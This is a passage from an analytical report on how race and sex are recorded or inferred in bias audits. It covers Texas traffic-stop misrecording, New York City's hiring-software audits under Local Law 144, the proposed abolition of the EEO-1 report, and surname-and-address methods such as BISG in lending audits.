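Luh (2022), in *Not so black and white*, examined whether Texas troopers from 2010 to 2015 recorded Hispanic drivers as white more often after failed searches than after successful ones. A biased trooper who searches Hispanic drivers on weak evidence will have many failed searches, and can make this bias harder to see by recording some of those drivers as white. Falsifying a driver's race after a successful search is riskier because the case may go to court, where a judge could notice the wrong entry. Honest mistakes, such as those made in poor light, should be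 about equally common whatever the search finds.

Because the troopers' entries were in doubt, Luh estimated each driver's race independently. A driver counted as Hispanic if at least about 90% of people with that surname were Hispanic and the driver lived in a ZIP code that was more than 75% Hispanic, or had an address in a Spanish-speaking country. Luh then compared the estimate with the trooper's entry, allowing for the time, county and type of vehicle.

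The two did not match in 26% of searches of drivers who were probably Hispanic. Mismatches were 2.3 percentage points more common when the search failed, which Luh takes as evidence that some troopers were hiding bias.

This is good evidence that the errors depended on the result of the search, but weaker evidence of motive. A trooper who finds drugs usually makes an arrest, spends longer with the driver and fills in more paperwork, so may record race more carefully. Even if the whole difference was deliberate, it accounts for only a small part of the 26%. The rest could come from copied licence data, careless troopers, deliberate misrecording that did not depend on the result, or errors in Luh's estimates of race.

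Luh's main estimates have also changed between drafts. Luh (2020) estimated that over 30% of troopers were misreporting race. In a later abstract, Luh described 24% of 130,240 searches as "masked", meaning that troopers had deliberately misrecorded race. In the 2022 paper, Luh more cautiously compares failed searches with successful ones.

Errors in the troopers' records of drivers' race reduced the measured bias by about a third. By the troopers' own entries, 38.1% of searches of white drivers and 27.7% of searches of Hispanic drivers succeeded, a gap of about 10 points. With Luh's estimates of race, the white rate was about 2 points higher and the Hispanic rate about 3 points lower, so the gap grew to about 15 points. Some of this reduction would have occurred even if every error had been random.

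Luh also scored individual troopers by how much more often they misrecorded failed searches than successful ones. Among the quarter of troopers with the highest scores, the recorded Hispanic hit rate was about 6 points higher, enough to make them look unbiased. This partly follows from how Luh defined the score, since recording fewer failed searches as Hispanic raises the recorded Hispanic hit rate. The individual scores are also too imprecise to be a good basis for disciplining anyone. They average 4 points, with a typical standard error of 50, because most troopers carry out few searches.

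Race labels recorded by child-protection investigators also hide disparities. *Unwarranted Disparity in High-Stakes Decisions* (Baron, Doyle and colleagues, 2024) compares the race investigators recorded for children with the children's self-reported race. Investigators misclassified only 8–9% of Black and white children, but these errors hid around 24% of the unwarranted disparity in foster care placements.

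### The case for recording what the officer sees

Texas tried to solve this problem by asking every driver their race, but Jack Glaser, an expert on racial profiling, objected. In the Dallas Observer's *Texas DPS Wants You to Solve Their Racial Identification Problem*, he argues that the race the officer perceives is the one that matters, because a biased officer reacts to that. He also thinks the question invades drivers' privacy.

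Recording observed race also allows a test that would be impossible with self-identified race. In *Testing for racial bias using inconsistent perceptions of race*, Gera and Pierson (2024) found 54,170 drivers whom troopers in Arizona, Colorado and Texas had recorded as Hispanic at one stop and white at another, and compared how troopers treated the same person each time.

Troopers were 0.4 percentage points more likely to search the same driver when they recorded the driver as Hispanic, a difference of about a quarter of the average search rate of 1.7%. Comparing each driver's stops removes the influence of anything constant between them, such as a long criminal record. The result held when Gera and Pierson controlled for location, time and officer. It applies only to people whose race troopers perceive inconsistently, but for them it is strong evidence that perceived race affects treatment.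 The comparison would not have been possible if the drivers had stated their own race and given the same answer each time.

The test works only if the entry reflects how the officer saw the driver's race before deciding to search. Gera and Pierson confirmed with all three agencies that the entries recorded the officer's perception, and they left out Texas data from before 2016 because of the evidence of deliberate misrecording. They also consider whether the search might have affected the entry, for instance if deciding to search a driver led a trooper to see that driver as Hispanic. They think this is unlikely, since people judge race very quickly, but note that it would also be a worrying form of bias.

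The argument for observed race supports recording the race an officer perceived, but it does not justify assuming that the officer entered it truthfully. In Texas, the trooper who recorded a driver's race had also decided whether to search and knew the result, so a biased trooper had a reason and an opportunity to falsify the record. Glaser concedes that asking drivers their race would make such falsification harder.

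Recording both the officer's perception of a driver's race and the driver's own answer would be better than choosing between them. The officer could enter the perceived race before any search, in a form that locks the entry, and the driver could answer separately. Texas's later procedure does part of this, but if the driver's correction replaces the trooper's entry, the record of what the trooper saw is lost. The City of Rosenberg's *Rosenberg Racial Profiling Report 2023* shows that police there still use the officer's best judgment when a driver does not state a race. If a department does not mark the source of each entry, its race column mixes officers' perceptions with drivers' own answers.

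For older data, an auditor can at least repeat Luh's check. The public COMPAS file includes defendants' names, so a researcher could compare how common usually Hispanic surnames are among people recorded as white whom police rearrested and among those they did not. A large difference would be a reason to distrust the false alarm rates for white and Hispanic defendants, though similar shares would not prove that the labels are right.

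## Race and sex categories in New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to have some hiring software audited every year for differences by race and sex. Such software can reject an applicant whom nobody at the company has seen, so the employer usually knows the applicant's race only if the applicant states it. The law takes its race and sex categories from a federal form, and the agency that runs the form now proposes to abolish it.

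### Which tools the law covers

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing the law in July 2023. According to DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), the law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to give each candidate a simple output, such as a score, a ranking or a recommendation. It applies only if the employer relies on that output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer who gives the score the same weight as an interview therefore needs no audit, even if a competitor needs one for relying more heavily on the same software.

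The job must be at an office in the city at least part of the time, or be a remote job attached to one. The law applies to early screening as well as final decisions, but only for people who have applied for a specific job or whom the employer is considering for promotion. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* FAQ (2023) confirms that the law exempts software that searches a bank of CVs for people to invite to apply.

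An independent auditor calculates the share of each group that the software selects, then divides it by the share for the group with the highest selection rate to get the impact ratio. If the software gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The employer must publish a summary of the results on its website. The law sets no minimum ratio and does not require an employer to stop using a tool with a low ratio, although other discrimination laws still apply.

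Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing the Audits* that the median can be a poor guide to what happens to applicants, because employers choose their own cut-offs. Suppose 50% of white applicants and 45% of Black applicants score above the median, a ratio of 0.90. If the employer interviews only the highest scorers, who make up 12% of white applicants and 6% of Black applicants, the ratio of interview rates is 0.50.

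### The categories of the EEO-1 report

The law's groups come from the EEO-1, a yearly report to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces the laws against job discrimination. Private employers with at least 100 workers must file it, as must some smaller federal contractors. They count their workers by sex, race and ethnicity in each of ten broad types of job. The form has two sex categories, male and female, and seven for race and ethnicity:

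1. Hispanic or Latino
2. White
3. Black or African American
4. Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander
5. Asian
6. Native American or Alaska Native
7. Two or more races

Categories 2 to 7 exclude Hispanic people. The auditor must report results by sex, by race and ethnicity, and for all 14 combinations, such as Asian women.

This avoids Folktables' problem with Hispanic origin. But it puts all Hispanic applicants in one group, so if a tool treats Black Hispanic applicants worse than white Hispanic ones, the required figures will not show it. The form also lacks the Middle Eastern or North African category in the 2024 federal race standard.

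The first EEO-1 form, in 1966, covered only four minority groups. Employers were told to judge workers' race by looking, and direct questions were "not encouraged" (EEOC, 2026). In 2005, the EEOC made self-identification the preferred method and announced the category for two or more races. But employers must still assign every worker to a category, and if a worker declines to answer, they may use employment records or an observer's judgement. EEO-1 figures therefore mix self-identified and observed race, and the published totals do not separate the two.

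New York City's audits use the EEO-1 race and sex categories, but DCWP does not let employers estimate an applicant's missing race or sex, or use software to infer it. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2023) contrasts this with the EEO-1, which accepts an observer's judgement. A woman who declines to state her race could therefore be recorded as "unknown" in the audit of the software that selected her, and later as "Asian" in her employer's EEO-1 report.

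The ban prevents auditors from treating a guess as an applicant's identity. It also rules out methods such as BISG, which estim
race from names and addresses. However, applicants who do not answer drop out of the calculation.

An employer that has too little data on real applicants, for example because it does not ask for their race, may use "test data" instead. The city forbids auditors to estimate a real applicant's race, but DCWP sets no requirements for how to produce test data, so auditors may invent applicants. About 16% of the audit reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected relied on test data. Some auditors made up applicants' scores with a random number generator, and in one audit every group in the test data had exactly the same selection rate. Such an audit does not measure how the tool treats real people.

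### Groups below 2% of the data

An auditor may leave a group out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data. The published summary must then give the reason, the number of applicants in the group and their selection or scoring rate, so a reader could still calculate the ratio.

In one of the sample audits in the DCWP rule, with about 2,600 applicants, only one of the 14 combined groups has an impact ratio below 0.8. The software selects 7 of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79. These women are less than 1% of the applicants, so the auditor could have left out their ratio, and no reported ratio would have been below 0.8. But if the software had selected one more of them, their ratio would have been 0.90. An auditor therefore has good reason not to treat the 0.79 as evidence of discrimination, but this doesn't justify hiding it.

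A small group can also distort every other group's ratio. Suppose a tool selects 50% of white applicants, 45% of Black applicants and 9 of the 10 Pacific Islanders in a pool of 1,000. If the auditor compares every group with Pacific Islanders, the ratio is 0.50 for Black applicants and 0.56 for white applicants. Excluding the ten Pacific Islanders gives a more sensible result in this case, a ratio of 0.90 for Black applicants compared with white applicants.

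Auditors chose the comparison group in different ways. Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio above 1 in 54% of the audits, which cannot happen if the auditor divides by the highest rate. Most of these came from one auditing firm, whose way of combining data sometimes meant dividing by another group's rate.

The 2% threshold is poorly designed because the reliability of a group's rate depends on the number of people in the group, not their share of the total. In an audit of 10 million applications, an auditor could leave out a group of 199,000, which is enough people to measure its selection rate almost exactly. Another of the city's examples has 168 applicants, so the auditor has to report a ratio for four Pacific Islander men, even though one man's score can change the group's rate by 25 percentage points. A minimum group size would work better, as would a margin of error beside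 every ratio.

Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, examined 13 different audit reports from the law's first months and found that auditors had left out 20% of the impact ratios under the 2% rule, mostly those for Indigenous groups. One audit, of a tool used by the property company Lendlease, gave no ratios for any race or ethnicity.

### Applicants of unknown race

Auditors leave people of unknown race or sex out of the ratios and report only how many there were. The rule does not require them to report how many of these people the software selected.

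Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, a total of 116 in 44 reports. In 83% of the audits, race or sex was missing for some applicants. In several, it was missing for more than half.

McCormack and Schwarz, in *Biased Algorithms are Deciding Who Gets Hired*, an article for the New York Civil Liberties Union, describe an extreme case in which the auditor calculated results by race from about 10 million applications, while the applicant's race was unknown in almost 40 million others. The published ratios cover only about a fifth of the applications. Even a sample this large may not be representative, because applicants chose whether to state their race.

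Applicants may have good reasons not to report their race or sex. McCormack and Schwarz mention research suggesting that people hesitate to share this information when they do not know how an employer will use it. Wright and colleagues cite a study in which employers' diversity statements encouraged minority applicants to reveal information that then led to discrimination against them. If applicants who expect discrimination are the most likely to leave the question blank, the audit will omit many of the people it is meant to protect.

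To find out how much the missing people could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the lowest and highest selection rate each group could have had. For each group in turn, they supposed that everyone of unknown race belonged to it, and that the tool had selected either none or all of them:

lowest rate = selected ÷ (applicants + unknown)

highest rate = (selected + unknown) ÷ (applicants + unknown)

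They then divided each rate by that of the most selected group, which they left unchanged. In 70% of cases, the lowest possible impact ratio was below 0.8, so counting the missing applicants could have revealed a failure of the four-fifths rule. They acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they instead assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of races and sexes as the others, the figure fell to 28%. Both percentages measure how often a ratio below 0.8 is possible given the published data, not how many tools discriminate.

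When data on race or sex is missing, the range of possible impact ratios is widest for small groups. In the city's sample audit of about 2,600 applicants, the race or sex of another 250 people is unknown. The impact ratio for Native Americans in the sample is 0.85, based on 41 applicants. If race was missing for all 250, the true ratio could be anywhere between 0.12 and 1.78, according to Gerchick's method.

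### A worked example

Suppose a tool selects 300 of 600 white applicants and 90 of 200 Black applicants. The selection rates are 50% and 45%, so the published impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.90. The tool also selects 40 of another 200 applicants who did not state their race. For simplicity, assume they are all either white or Black.

| Who the 200 applicants are | White rate | Black rate | Black rate ÷ white rate |
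|---|---|---|---|
| Left out, as in the published audit | 300 of 600 (50%) | 90 of 200 (45%) | 0.90 |
| Three-quarters white, like the others | 330 of 750 (44%) | 100 of 250 (40%) | 0.91 |
| All white | 340 of 800 (42.5%) | 90 of 200 (45%) | 1.06 |
| All Black | 300 of 600 (50%) | 130 of 400 (32.5%) | 0.65 |
| The 40 selected are white and the 160 rejected are Black | 340 of 640 (53%) | 90 of 360 (25%) | 0.47 |

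The second row also uses an assumed selection rate of 20% for the unknown applicants in each group. Its ratio is almost the same as the published audit's, so leaving out applicants who decline to answer has little effect on the ratio if they resemble those who answer. The last row shows an unlikely worst case.

An auditor can make the range more useful by working out what would change the conclusion. If the tool selected 20% of the applicants of unknown race, regardless of their race, the ratio would fall below 0.8 once slightly more than half of them were Black. Only a quarter of the applicants who stated their race are Black, so Black applicants would have to be about twice as common among those who declined to state it. An employer could test whether that is plausible by asking a sample of those who declined again and clearly promising that nobody involved in hiring will see their answers.

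The example depends on knowing that the tool selected 40 of the unknown applicants, a number the city does not require. If all 200 unknown applicants were Black, the ratio would be exactly 0.65, but a reader without that number could say only that it was between 0.45 and 1.45. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors publish selection rates for applicants who did not answer, along with the range of possible ratios. The employer already has this information, so publishing it would take almost no effort.

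### What employers publish

The published audits probably don't represent hiring software in general. In late 2023 Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers, and found audits for 18. They could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their software and do not have to explain the decision.

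Employers also have a reason to withhold bad results. A low ratio does not violate Local Law 144, but a rejected applicant could use it in a discrimination lawsuit. Of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues counted, only nine were below 0.8. They report that some auditors interviewed for a related study had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. The later, larger collection by Gerchick and colleagues looks less favourable, with at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. All of those low ratios came from comparisons by race, alone or combined with sex.

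In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement of the law. City officials had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

### The categories as a legal floor

The best defence of the EEO-1 categories is that they are only a minimum. DCWP describes its requirements this way and allows auditors to add further explanation, so an auditor with suitable data could report on Black Hispanic applicants separately or divide the Asian category.

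A fixed minimum set of categories lets readers compare one company's audit with another's, and large employers already use these categories. It also makes it harder for employers to choose whichever grouping makes their software look fair, a risk that Abdu and colleagues identified in research papers. If auditors chose their own categories, some would choose better ones, but employers could pick an auditor whose categories favored them.

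But Gerchick and colleagues found that nearly every audit covered only the required groups, and that some auditors departed even from those. They want future laws to keep standard categories but add characteristics such as disability, age and pregnancy. New York's experience suggests that legislators who want finer categories will have to require them.

### The proposal to end the EEO-1 report

On 21 July 2026 the EEOC voted 2 to 1 to propose abolishing the EEO-1, along with similar reports from unions, state and local governments, and schools. The agency would still request data on race and sex when investigating a particular employer.

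The EEOC argues first that the categories are arbitrary, since they allow a comparison between Asian and white workers but not between Koreans and Indians. Its own history supports this argument. In 1966, Vietnamese workers belonged to none of the minority groups on the EEO-1 form. The instructions for a related report classified them as white in 1973, and by 1978 the EEO-1 classified them as "Asian or Pacific Islander".

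Second, it argues that employers may misuse the figures. A company that sees few women or Black workers in a job might favour them illegally to correct the imbalance, although an imbalance alone does not prove discrimination. A company with balanced figures might wrongly conclude that it has nothing to fix.

The third argument is constitutional. US courts allow the government to classify people by race only for a compelling reason and by narrowly tailored means. The EEOC contends that collecting data from every large employer, even when no one has complained, is too broad. It acknowledges that a federal court rejected a similar challenge to the census race question in 2000, but argues that the EEO-1 goes beyond collecting data because its categories help choose "winners and losers".

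Cost is another reason. The EEOC estimates that ending the reports would save about $278 million a year, nearly all of it for private employers. With about 110,000 employers filing, that is roughly $2,500 each.

The criticism of the categories is largely right, but it is at least as good a reason to improve them as to abolish the report. The evidence that the report is misused is weaker, because the court cases the EEOC cites concern employers' own diversity programmes and targets and do not show that filing the report led anyone to discriminate.

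Relying on complaints would also work badly for hiring software. Rejected applicants rarely know how the software treated anyone else, so they have little reason to suspect discrimination. According to *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (Olson and Savage, 2026), the EEOC has used the reports to set its enforcement priorities and inform some investigations. Former Democratic commissioners and civil rights groups say that ending the collection would deprive the agency of a critical tool for finding patterns of discrimination. *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers* (Greene, 2026) notes that the public would also lose information, such as how many women and members of minorities hold top jobs.

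The EEOC scheduled a public hearing for 11 August and accepted comments until 24 August. The law firm Proskauer's *EEOC Moves to End Demographic Reporting* (2026) stresses that the July vote did not itself change employers' duties, because the agency must adopt a final rule first. Federal agencies also need clearance from the Office of Management and Budget to collect such data, and the clearance for the existing form, the EEO-1, ran only to 30 November 2026. The EEOC had already collected the three years of reports covered by that clearance, so it would need a new one to collect more, even if it abandoned the proposal.

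### What abolition would do to the city's law

Ending the EEO-1 would not directly remove the labels that hiring auditors use, because the form counts employees and the audits cover applicants. According to DirectEmployers (2026), an association of employers, the proposal also does not affect employers' separate duty to keep demographic records under federal guidelines on hiring tests and other selection methods. Employment Law Worldview (2026), a legal blog, advises employers that state and local reporting laws would still apply.

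New York's rule defines a category as one "required to be reported" by employers under section 1602.7 of the federal employment regulations, as the EEO-1 designates it, rather than defining the groups itself. The EEOC would delete that section and reuse its number for a provision that exempts schools from a record-keeping rule for state and local governments. The city's definition would then refer to a requirement that no longer existed.

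An employer could argue that no categories remained, so an auditor had nothing to calculate. The city could reply that it had adopted the categories as they stood in 2023, so their later removal from federal law made no difference. Both readings are plausible, and the uncertainty would weaken a law that already depends on employers to decide whether it applies to them.

The city could remove the doubt by writing the seven race and ethnicity categories and the two sex categories into its own law. Colorado has decided to fix the format by statute, which protects it from a federal repeal. But a fixed list stays the same until legislators amend it, and if New York copied the present one, it would still lack a separate category for applicants of Lebanese or Egyptian origin. A law that follows the federal categories would pick up improvements to them automatically, but would also be exposed to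 decisions such as this one and the proposal to remove race from the 2030 census.

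## Lending audits that infer race from surname and address

Auditors of American loans often have to estimate an applicant's race from surname and address, usually with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), because federal law generally stops lenders from asking. New York City, by contrast, forbids guessing an applicant's race in hiring audits.

### Which lenders record race

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex and several other characteristics. Regulation B, which implements the act, also generally bars them from asking about race, since a lender cannot easily act on something it does not know. But the ban also prevents anyone from directly comparing how lenders treat different groups in car loans, credit cards or student loans. Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, note a narrow exception that lets lenders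 invite applicants to state their race voluntarily, if they use the answers only to check their own compliance.

Mortgage lenders, by contrast, must ask applicants for their race, ethnicity and sex and report this information under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act. If an in-person applicant declines to answer, the loan officer must record the information based on the applicant's appearance and surname. If an applicant declines by telephone or online, the lender reports that the applicant did not provide the information. Mortgage data therefore mix self-identified and observed race, although since 2018 lenders have had to mark the entries that an employee supplied.

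For other loans, regulators used to rely on surnames or addresses alone. The Federal Reserve, for example, identified Hispanic car buyers from a census list of Spanish surnames. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which supervises consumer lenders, instead adopted BISG, a method that health researchers had developed to combine surnames and addresses. The CFPB's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014) describes the method and tests it on mortgage applicants.

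### How BISG calculates a probability

BISG starts with the racial make-up of everyone in the country who has the applicant's surname. It then adjusts those shares according to where the applicant lives:

P(race | surname, area) = P(race | surname) × P(area | race) ÷ the sum of the same product over all races

P(area | race) is the share of a race's national population that lives in the applicant's area. Dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to one.

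In a hypothetical case, 40% of people with a borrower's surname are Black and 60% are white. Her area contains 0.02% of the country's Black adults and 0.005% of its white adults.

| | P(race given surname) | P(area given race) | Product | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.4 | 0.0002 | 0.00008 | 0.73 |
| White | 0.6 | 0.00005 | 0.00003 | 0.27 |

The result makes sense even though most people with her surname and most of her neighbours are white, because her surname and her area are each strong evidence that she is Black, and together they are stronger. Black people are only about 15% of the two groups nationally, but they are 40% of those with her surname and 41% of those in her area. By the 2010 adult counts that the CFPB used, the area would have about 5,500 Black and 7,900 white adults.

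Some auditors turn the probabilities into labels with a cut-off, often 0.8. In the version the CFPB describes, anyone whose probability of being Black is below 0.8 counts as not Black, so a borrower with a 0.73 probability of being Black and a 0.27 probability of being white would join the comparison group. Chen and colleagues study a version that drops her from the audit because neither probability is above 0.8. Among 100 borrowers like her, 73 would be Black, and neither version would count any of them as Black. Auditors can instead use the probabilities as weights, so that her loan counts as 0.73 of a Black borrower's and 0.27 of a white borrower's.

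BISG assumes that surname and address are independent once race is known, so that a Black person named Jones is no more likely than any other Black person to live in a particular area. This assumption fails when relatives with the same surname live near one another. It also fails when race categories are broad. Nguyen is a Vietnamese name, so an Asian person named Nguyen is more likely than other Asian people to live in a Vietnamese neighbourhood. But BISG treats a Vietnamese and an Indian neighbourhood alike if they contain the same share of the country's Asian population.

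### The census inputs

The CFPB's original surname table came from the 2000 census. It listed 151,671 surnames, each held by at least 100 people, and covered about 90% of the population. The CFPB dropped anyone whose surname was not on the list. In its mortgage test, it dropped 26,363 of 216,798 applications (12%) because the surname had no match or the address was unusable.

The area data are census counts of adults by race. When the CFPB has a full street address, it uses the block group, a small part of a neighbourhood. When the address is less exact, it uses the whole ZIP code, which may be much more racially mixed.

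Both inputs divide people into six groups: Hispanic, white, Black, Asian or Pacific Islander, American Indian or Alaska Native, and multiracial. The last five exclude Hispanic people, so an auditor who uses BISG cannot compare Black Hispanic borrowers with white Hispanic borrowers. People of Middle Eastern origin count as white. If a lender charged Lebanese customers more, those charges would raise the white average and make the gaps between white borrowers and other groups look smaller. The area counts also include "Some Other Race", which the surname table lacks, so the CFPB uses a statistical formula to redistribute those people among the six groups.

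The 2020 census coding rules affect BISG less than one might expect. Most of the people whom the census newly counted as multiracial were Hispanic, and BISG classes them as Hispanic whatever their race. BISG's area input is the share of each group's national total who live in that area, so doubling the multiracial count everywhere would leave it unchanged. But the recoding can distort the estimates if it affected some areas more than others, for instance areas where many white residents wrote in Cherokee ancestry.

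An auditor should check the year of each input, because the CFPB updated them separately. According to the CFPB's *proxy methodology*, the notes that accompany its software, examiners began using surname data from the 2010 census in April 2017 and area counts from the 2020 census in April 2024. The 2024 version therefore combines surname data coded under the 2010 rules with area counts coded under the 2020 rules.

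In April 2026, the Census Bureau's *Most Common First Names and Last Names in the 2020 Census* (2026) announced tables of names by race and Hispanic origin, including the first census data on first names since 1990. *Frequently Occurring First Names and Last Names in the 2020 Census* (2026) lists 156,621 surnames and 53,615 first names. The bureau's privacy protection alters the counts and makes some negative, though the bureau corrects the negative counts in the standard files. These changes matter most for rare names, where a few people can shift the racial shares. If the bureau drops the race question in 2030, these may be the last such tables for some time.

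### Accuracy by group

The CFPB compared BISG estimates with the race reported for 190,435 mortgage applicants in 2011 and 2012. The last column of the table, calculated from the CFPB's published counts, gives the share of each group that BISG would identify with a cut-off of 0.8.

| Group | Reported share of applicants | Share estimated by BISG | Chance of ranking a member above a non-member | Members found by an 0.8 cut-off |
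|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 82.9% | 79.7% | 94% | 88% |
| Hispanic | 5.8% | 6.1% | 94% | 65% |
| Black | 6.2% | 7.5% | 95% | 39% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 4.5% | 5.0% | 97% | 73% |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 0.1% | 0.2% | 68% | 1 of 248 |
| Multiracial | 0.4% | 1.4% | 68% | none of 741 |

BISG ranks people well for the four largest groups. If an auditor picks one Black and one non-Black applicant at random, BISG will give the Black applicant the higher probability of being Black 95% of the time. It does poorly for American Indian and multiracial applicants, where the figure is 68%, compared with 50% for random guessing. BISG gave five applicants a probability of at least 90% of being American Indian, and all five had reported being white.

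The probabilities were slightly inaccurate. Among the 1,407 applicants with a Black probability between 70% and 80%, like the borrower in the example, 68% had reported being Black. BISG also overestimated the total number of Black applicants by a fifth. The CFPB suggests that this is because BISG uses data on the whole population, and mortgage applicants are more likely to be white than the population as a whole.

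These figures may still be too favourable. Loan officers probably inferred some of the reported races from surnames. If an officer recorded Mr Garcia as Hispanic because of his name, BISG's estimate would match the record even if Mr Garcia did not consider himself Hispanic.

Overall accuracy hides most of these differences. *STRATA* (2025), which proposes an alternative to BISG for fair lending, cites a test on Florida voters in which BISG was 85% accurate overall but missed 99% of people in the "Other" category. An auditor who labelled everyone in the CFPB's sample white would be 83% accurate.

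The figure for Black applicants is low because Black and white Americans share many surnames, so BISG relies more on the address. In the CFPB's test, surnames alone predicted whether someone was Asian about as well as full BISG did, but predicted whether someone was Black much less well than addresses did. The Black borrowers who pass a high cut-off therefore tend to live in mostly Black neighbourhoods, and their loans may differ from those of Black borrowers elsewhere.

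### Why cut-offs and weights give different gaps

Chen and colleagues use an example of two neighbourhoods to show how this can distort an audit. A bank has 100 applicants in a richer neighbourhood, 70 white and 30 Black, and 100 in a poorer one, 30 white and 70 Black. The auditor knows only each applicant's neighbourhood. With a cut-off of 0.5, the auditor counts everyone in the richer neighbourhood as white and everyone in the poorer one as Black.

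The table gives the difference between the white and Black approval rates under three lending policies. The first two are from Chen and colleagues, and the third is an added case in which the bank favours white applicants.

| Bank's policy | True gap | Gap with a cut-off | Gap with weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everyone in the richer neighbourhood and nobody in the poorer one | 40 points | 100 points | 40 points |
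| Approves Black applicants 10 points more often than their white neighbours | 10 points | 46 points | 18 points |
| Approves white applicants 20 points more often than their Black neighbours | 40 points | 58 points | 23 points |

Under the first policy, the cut-off labels the 30 successful Black applicants as white and the 30 rejected white applicants as Black. Random mistakes would shrink the measured gap, but these widen it because they depend on the bank's decision. Weights give the correct gap because the bank treats neighbours of different races alike.

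Weights fail when it does not. Under the third policy, the bank approves 90% of white and 70% of Black applicants in the richer neighbourhood, and 40% and 20% in the poorer one. An auditor who uses weights has to give both races the neighbourhood's average approval rate, which hides most of the difference between neighbours. If that difference, d, is the same everywhere, then

weighted gap = true gap − d × average of p(1 − p) ÷ P(1 − P),

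where p is each applicant's probability of being Black and P is the overall Black share. Here the error is 0.2 × 0.21 ÷ 0.25, or about 17 points. Half of the true 40-point gap comes from where people live and half from the bank's unequal treatment of neighbours. The weights capture all of the first half but only about 3 of the 20 points in the second. They are therefore least reliable for the kind of discrimination that an auditor most wants to find.

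Chen and colleagues examined about 17 million mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012. Cut-offs overstated the approval gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, while weights understated them. Cut-offs overstated the gaps mainly because they select Black and Hispanic applicants who live where their own group is concentrated, and these applicants had lower approval rates than members of the same group elsewhere. Raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.9 made the overstatement worse and increased the share of applicants left unclassified from 6.5% to 63%. The public data contain no surnames, so the study inferred race from address alone. Full BISG should make fewer mistakes, particularly for Hispanic and Asian applicants.

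The CFPB had warned of the opposite problem, that cut-offs might make gaps look smaller. This can happen when most of the labelling mistakes in a set of loans are unrelated to the lender's decision.

*How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* measures both effects, using 1.85 million North Carolina voters who reported their race when they registered. It labels each voter with the most probable race, based on first name, surname and ZIP code. Even with first names, this method labels only 65% of Black voters as Black and 32% as white. The study then assigns each voter the average car insurance premium for a standard driver of the same age and sex in the same ZIP code.

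Based on voters' self-reported race, Black voters' premiums were $2.66 a month higher than white voters'. If the labelling mistakes had been unrelated to premiums within each race, the measured gap would have fallen to $1.71. The estimated labels instead gave a gap of $3.42, because the mistakes varied with the racial make-up and wealth of the ZIP code, which also affected premiums. After controlling for age, sex and local income, poverty and unemployment, the gap was still $2.27 with the estimated labels, compared with $1.74 with self-reported race. This is a severe test, since the study assigned premiums by ZIP code, whereas a real lender also considers each person's finances.

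### What names and addresses can establish

A more cautious auditor can report every gap that is consistent with the data. In the earlier example, BISG correctly estimates that 73 of 100 applicants with the same surname and area are Black and 27 are white. The bank approves 50 of the 100. At least 23 of those approved must be Black, because only 27 applicants are white, and all 50 could be Black.

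| Approved applicants | Black approval rate | White approval rate |
|---|---|---|
| 23 Black, 27 white | 32% | 100% |
| 50 Black, none white | 68% | 0% |

The bank might therefore favour white or Black applicants by up to 68 percentage points, or favour neither. More loan records of the same kind would not narrow this range, because the uncertainty comes from not knowing which applicants are Black.

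Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019) prove in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* that the data are consistent with more than one racial gap unless clues such as surname and address perfectly predict either race or the lender's decision. An auditor can get a single figure by assuming that race and the decision are unrelated among people with the same clues. But this assumes that the lender treats neighbours with the same surname alike whatever their race, which is part of what the audit should test.

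Kallus and colleagues calculated the range of possible gaps for 14,903 mortgage applications, using county, income or both to predict race. Every range included the true gap but was wide enough to include zero as well. This was harder than a normal BISG audit because the data had no surnames and a county is much larger than a neighbourhood.

The ranges can be useful when race is predicted from better information. In a second test, Kallus and colleagues predicted race from patients' genes to assess a model that recommends doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. Among patients who needed a high dose, the model was less likely to recommend one for Asian patients than for others, and no possible assignment of race could eliminate this gap. The same data could not show whether the model treated Black patients better or worse than white patients. An auditor who reports a range can sometimes establish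 that a gap exists, but may also get an inconclusive result.

### Newer methods

The most important recent improvement is BIRDiE, a method developed by McCartan, Fisher and colleagues that changes how auditors use the probabilities. It estimates racial gaps from differences in outcomes between surnames. If, in one area, the bank approves 70% of applicants whose probability of being Black is 0.2 and 54% of those whose probability is 0.6, the approval rate falls by 16 points as the probability rises by 0.4. That implies a gap of 40 points between white and Black applicants (78% against 38%). Because the method compares people in the same area, it does not confuse the effect of living in a poor neighbourhood with that of being Black.

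BIRDiE instead assumes that surnames are unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race in the same area. *$\ell$BISG* (2026) calls this more plausible than the assumption behind ordinary weights. The assumption could still fail if, for example, Hispanic applicants with less common Spanish surnames were more recent immigrants with shorter credit histories. In a test on North Carolina voters, BIRDiE reduced the error in estimated racial differences in party registration by up to 84%, but the result might differ for lending data.

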